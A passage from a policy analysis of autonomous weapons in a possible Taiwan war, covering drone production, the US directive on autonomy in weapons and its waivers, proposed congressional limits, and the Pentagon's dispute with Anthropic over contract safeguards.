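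Taiwan would also start from a low base. Hanacek and Richards put its output at 8,000 to 10,000 drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 by 2028. Ukraine plans to buy almost 25,000 a day in 2026, more than twice what Taiwan makes in a year. At its present output, Taiwan would need more than 20 years to build the 208,200 attack drones its cabinet wants. Ukraine placed its first order for 10,000 AI drones after more than two years of war, while the fight for Taiwan lasted between one and ten weeks in most of the CSIS invasion games.

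Ukraine's experience would apply best to fighting near Taiwan's beaches. Hanacek and Richards point out that a light battery-powered drone could carry a 10-pound explosive from a hidden position on Taiwan to a landing craft offshore, while a Chinese drone carrying the same load across the strait would have to weigh several hundred pounds. Ukraine's guidance modules and quick training would suit these short-range attacks.

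Farther out, Taiwan and the United States would need larger drones, antiship missiles and naval craft, which take longer to design and build. CSIS listed extending autonomy to land, sea and underwater vehicles among Ukraine's main remaining challenges.

The United States could adapt more like Ukraine has, because its factories would probably keep working, but it would still have to get the results to Taiwan.

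### Whether AI-written software would shorten the wait

AI agents can now rewrite large programs in days or weeks, so a military might hope to write its new targeting software almost at once. In an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, the Pentagon told its organizations to use AI to modernize software and deliver it faster, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

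But the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as code people write. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, which would presumably include choosing targets. Developers must also record which models and datasets they used. So AI can speed up coding, but human review may become the bottleneck if there are ten times as many changes to check.

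Suppose Country A's 90 days consist of one day to issue the order, 15 to write the software, 15 to test it, 39 to fit the hardware and 20 to train the units, one after another. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the program takes 76 days. If AI also helps cut the testing to five days, it takes 66. The fighting settles the war on day 21, so the program still finishes 45 days too late. AI cannot make a module arrive sooner from an overseas factory, give a commander experience of trusting it, or collect pictures of an enemy decoy that no drone has yet seen.

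If Country A fitted the hardware and trained its units before the war, it would need 31 days without AI and 17 days with it, even if testing still took the full 15 days. Faster coding would then bring its drones into a three-week war four days before the end. An unprepared Country A would miss that war even with faster coding.

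## What governments are choosing now, and whether their limits would hold in wartime

Country A took only one day to order its drones to attack without approval. A real government might take longer, because its own rules may forbid the change until someone with the authority sets them aside. The United States has published its rules, so we can use them to judge how long such a limit might last once a war began.

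### What the US rules require

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander might meet that standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then releasing a drone that finds a target ship on its own. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

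Officials often describe stricter limits than the directive sets, though they may be describing current practice accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the military ensures that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." Good Morning America (2026) reported that President Trump told *Time* in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions.

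The directive relies mainly on review by senior officials. Three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The table applies the directive's definitions to some weapons that a war over Taiwan might involve.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that can only home in on a ship an operator picked | No |
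| Drone that can only attack ships in one particular flotilla an operator picked | No |
| Drone that may attack any landing ship in an area | Yes, twice |
| Drone with that last mode installed but switched off | Yes, twice |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while the crew can stop it | No |
| Naval mine | The directive does not cover mines |

The second row gives operators a lot of room. An operator could assign 100 drones to a Chinese flotilla before jamming cut the link, and the drones could then choose among its ships without counting as autonomous weapons. Just Security points out that if a swarm sets off to attack a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives, the directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Ships under attack might also scatter, which would raise the same question.

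The fourth row matters most for a state that wants to prepare without delegating. The United States may build an autonomous mode, test it and leave it off, but officials must review the weapon in peacetime as if they meant to use it.

Some weapons are already close to this point. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and by some measures they could count as autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The limit on such a weapon comes from doctrine and policy rather than its engineering.

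Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons are in this position. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the review process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. China would therefore have trouble distinguishing an American force that could hand control to AI tomorrow from one that would need a year.

### How quickly officials could lift the limits

The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any of four senior officials. If the officials agreed, they could complete a waiver in an afternoon. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to tell Congress.

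A field commander could not do this alone. The directive bars regional commanders from using a weapon autonomously, or modifying it to work that way, without specific approval. Some uses are exempt, such as defending a ship against missiles. For the rest, approval would have to come from Washington, which would be easier to reach from Hawaii than from a bunker on Taiwan that had lost its cable connections.

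The waiver covers only the senior review, so it could help a government win a short war only with weapons it had already built and tested. The military would still have to test the weapon realistically, train its operators, check that it complied with the law of war and design it to allow human judgment. Suppose Country A had the same rules and its review before fielding took 40 days. If its autonomous drones were built, tested and waiting for that review, a waiver on the first day would bring them into the 21-day war almost at once. Without the waiver, they would arrive 19 days after the war ended. If Country A still had to complete its 90-day program, the waiver would cut the total from 130 days to 90, which would still be too late.

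The remaining safeguards are not secure either. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive, so the office that grants waivers could also replace the testing rules, and a long war would give it a strong reason to do so. The directive requires a new review whenever a weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. In Ukraine, such changes can occur every few months. Officials who had to keep reviewing the same drone would soon want a standing exemption.

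The war with Iran is a small test of whether limits hold in combat. US air defenders kept a person ordering each Patriot engagement, but they were fighting a much weaker enemy, and the Army was already wary of Patriot's automatic mode. It's hard to say what the same crews would do on Guam with 40 missiles coming in.

Targeting in that war also shows how much speed a military can gain without changing the rule that people must approve strikes. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people presumably shared the work. Early in the war, a US strike hit a girls' school that the military had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If people approve strikes at that rate, the rule can survive the war while they put less judgment into each approval.

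### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. A commander could satisfy that definition by watching one wave of drones and changing the orders for the next, without approving any strike.

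The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating." Army Times (2026) reported that he cited better technology, what adversaries might do and lessons from Iran. He expected the rules to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often. He did not mention how long a war might last.

Critics thought 90 days was too short. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if the revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In Small Wars Journal, the researcher Tsotniashvili objected that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would provide it, and argued that such ambiguity helps those who deploy the weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official,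 was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that he and his colleagues had written the directive so that it could adapt to new technology.

The deadline for the new version was September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 rules on review and waivers may have changed.

Annual review could weaken the limits even if the first revision changes little. The 2012 directive stood for more than ten years. If officials reconsider the rules every year, they can respond to mistakes sooner, but they can also loosen a limit in steps too small to attract attention.

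### Limits that Congress has proposed

A law would be harder to change quickly than a Pentagon directive. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text for the annual defense policy bill that would write the senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The military would have to keep records of how the weapons chose their targets, and report failures and near misses to a central repository. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

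Much of the Senate text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon after deployment. Nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its radio link, so a strict reading would rule out the drones that CNAS wants to send against Chinese ships far from shore. Lawmakers would probably face pressure to read it loosely.

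The Senate text also bans the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the kind of delegation that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. The ban would do little to hinder a military in a conventional war over Taiwan, because the arguments about jamming and crew shortages there concern drones and interceptors. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

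Bill text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory would give the Pentagon 30 days to notify Congress of a waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. In the 21-day war, the notice could arrive more than a week after the fighting had settled the outcome. In a war lasting years, the notice would do much more to control delegation, because Congress would have time to object, cut funding or demand an end date.

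Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, would let operational commanders waive the minimum and would exempt some time-critical uses. Even people who want firm limits apparently expect commanders to need exceptions. An absolute rule might fail sooner, since a government that could not legally suspend it might ignore it or refuse to adopt it.

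Limits also depend on good testing. Liang notes that the Senate text relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. With fewer testers, the military would have fewer tested autonomous weapons when a war began, and officials would have more reason to use untested ones.

Congress had not settled the matter by October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong limits in the final bill.

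### A supplier's attempt to set limits

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to impose a limit by contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, reportedly including in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude, and officials worried that the company might refuse to approve some uses. The officials reportedly asked AI companies to permit use of their models for "all lawful purposes."

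Anthropic refused to remove two safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang writes that in February and March the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. NSPM-11 then ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval. It also directed them, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

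The government has a reasonable military argument. A state that plans to require human approval in peacetime and drop the requirement in a war needs to be sure it can. If its targeting software came from a company that forbade autonomous use, it might have to replace the software while fighting, which would take far longer than issuing a waiver. A supplier's veto could push a cautious government to resolve the restriction before a war. Ukraine's trouble with Starshield shows why officials dislike depending on a company's decisions. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told a hearing that private companies should not decide the rules and that Congress should set limits.

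But the government demanded an end to the restriction in peacetime as well as in war, before Congress had passed its own limits. A contract could instead have kept the restriction until the president formally declared an emergency, with the company agreeing in advance to lift it then. That would have preserved the government's ability to delegate control to AI and made someone accountable for that decision.

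The dispute also shows that one supplier can do little alone. If several companies sell comparable models, the military can switch to one with looser terms, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several suppliers. A refusal might still delay a program, which would matter if war came during the delay.

### What officials say the new money is for

US spending plans for military autonomy have grown much faster than the rules have changed. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons, had a budget of $225 million for 2026. Army Times reported that the administration asked for $55 billion for 2027, about 244 times as much. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at the same May hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had expected.

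Hegseth has also been reorganizing the people who would use them. In July he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would combine buying and operations so that troops and engineers could change equipment quickly. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt."

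That argument makes the most sense for a long war, although Hegseth did not say so. A force that expected to win or lose in three weeks would care more about the drones it had on the first day than about how fast it could redesign them. The command's approved mission also suits a long war. Vincent quotes a November 30 memo that calls for the command to "deliver persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange," meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. That matters most when both sides expect to keep firing for months.

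The name of the team preparing the command fits this less well. Hegseth called it Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army, but as Vincent points out, France won the war about 38 years later.

Hegseth's January memorandum stresses speed and reads more like preparation for a short war than a long one. Admiral Paparo's drone plan for the Taiwan Strait also assumes the first weeks will be critical. These officials may not have agreed on how long a war would last, or may not think they need to.

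Senators have given other reasons. The Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a similar command, and in Breaking Defense (2026) a staff member said members thought warfare was changing so quickly that "we need some measure of centralization." The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that only steady increases in funding, not one-time sums, will fix thin munitions stocks and limited factory capacity. Steady increases suit a rivalry lasting many years, with or without a war.

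### Chinese and Taiwanese choices

Chinese policy is harder to judge. In its memorandum, the White House accuses unnamed competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," but gives no examples. The accusation may be true of Russia, whose V2U drone seems to choose its own targets, but it is weak evidence about the PLA, which has fought no recent war that would show what it would let machines do.

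PLA doctrine favors a quick victory, so a Chinese planner might conclude that autonomous weapons had to be ready on the first day of a war. But neither that doctrine nor the Chinese writing on Ukraine that Rinaldi surveys shows whether a Chinese drone crew would need permission to attack. Beijing also has less need than Washington to decide in public. It could keep a rule requiring approval for attacks until the week of an invasion, if it had already tested operating without one.

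Taiwan's visible choices are about how many drones to acquire. The 208,200 attack drones its cabinet wants would last a month at nearly 7,000 a day, or 18 months at about 385 a day, so we can't tell from the figure how long the government expects to fight. Yau, the Taiwanese academic who wants the island to repair and improve drones during a war, is thinking about a long one. For a short war, Taiwan would need to decide beforehand whether a crew cut off from Taipei may let its drones choose their own targets, since the crew might have no chance to ask.

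### Cost, manpower, industry and politics

Governments might be buying autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to how long they expect a war to last, and those reasons would persist even if everyone agreed about Taiwan.

Iran used cheap drones against US forces in the Persian Gulf, and the United States used up interceptors that take years to replace. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon to buy low-cost munitions faster and test new air-defense interceptors. Cost is a reason to buy cheap weapons in large numbers, but a drone costs about the same whether or not an operator has to approve its attack.

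Saving manpower is less of a motive in the American case. Hegseth is creating new career fields for robotics specialists, so for now the Pentagon expects to need more trained people. Saving manpower would matter more to an army that had lost many soldiers, as Ukraine's has.

Industry has a clear interest in the spending. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded Anduril, was a special guest at Hegseth's speech. Hegseth named him a co-director of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, alongside Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, which could make a modest system sound like one that rivals must match. But companies with a commercial interest don't always seek fewer limits. Anthropic also sells to the Pentagon, and it risked that business to keep one of its limits in place.

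Party politics affects the rules more than the purchases. Trump presents faster adoption as a break with previous administrations, and Democrats introduced most of the bills to restrict autonomous weapons. But the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the Democratic text, and neither party's leaders on the committee opposed the weapons themselves. Ernst, a Republican, and Slotkin, a Democrat, both wanted clearer rules.

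Fear of rivals is still part of the explanation, since Michael cited adversaries when he called for a new directive. But if American officials expected a three-week war, they would probably be approving autonomous modes in advance, stocking the weapons near Taiwan and practicing the order to switch those modes on. They may be doing this in secret, but in public they are mostly creating offices, career paths and a command that will not be ready until late 2027.
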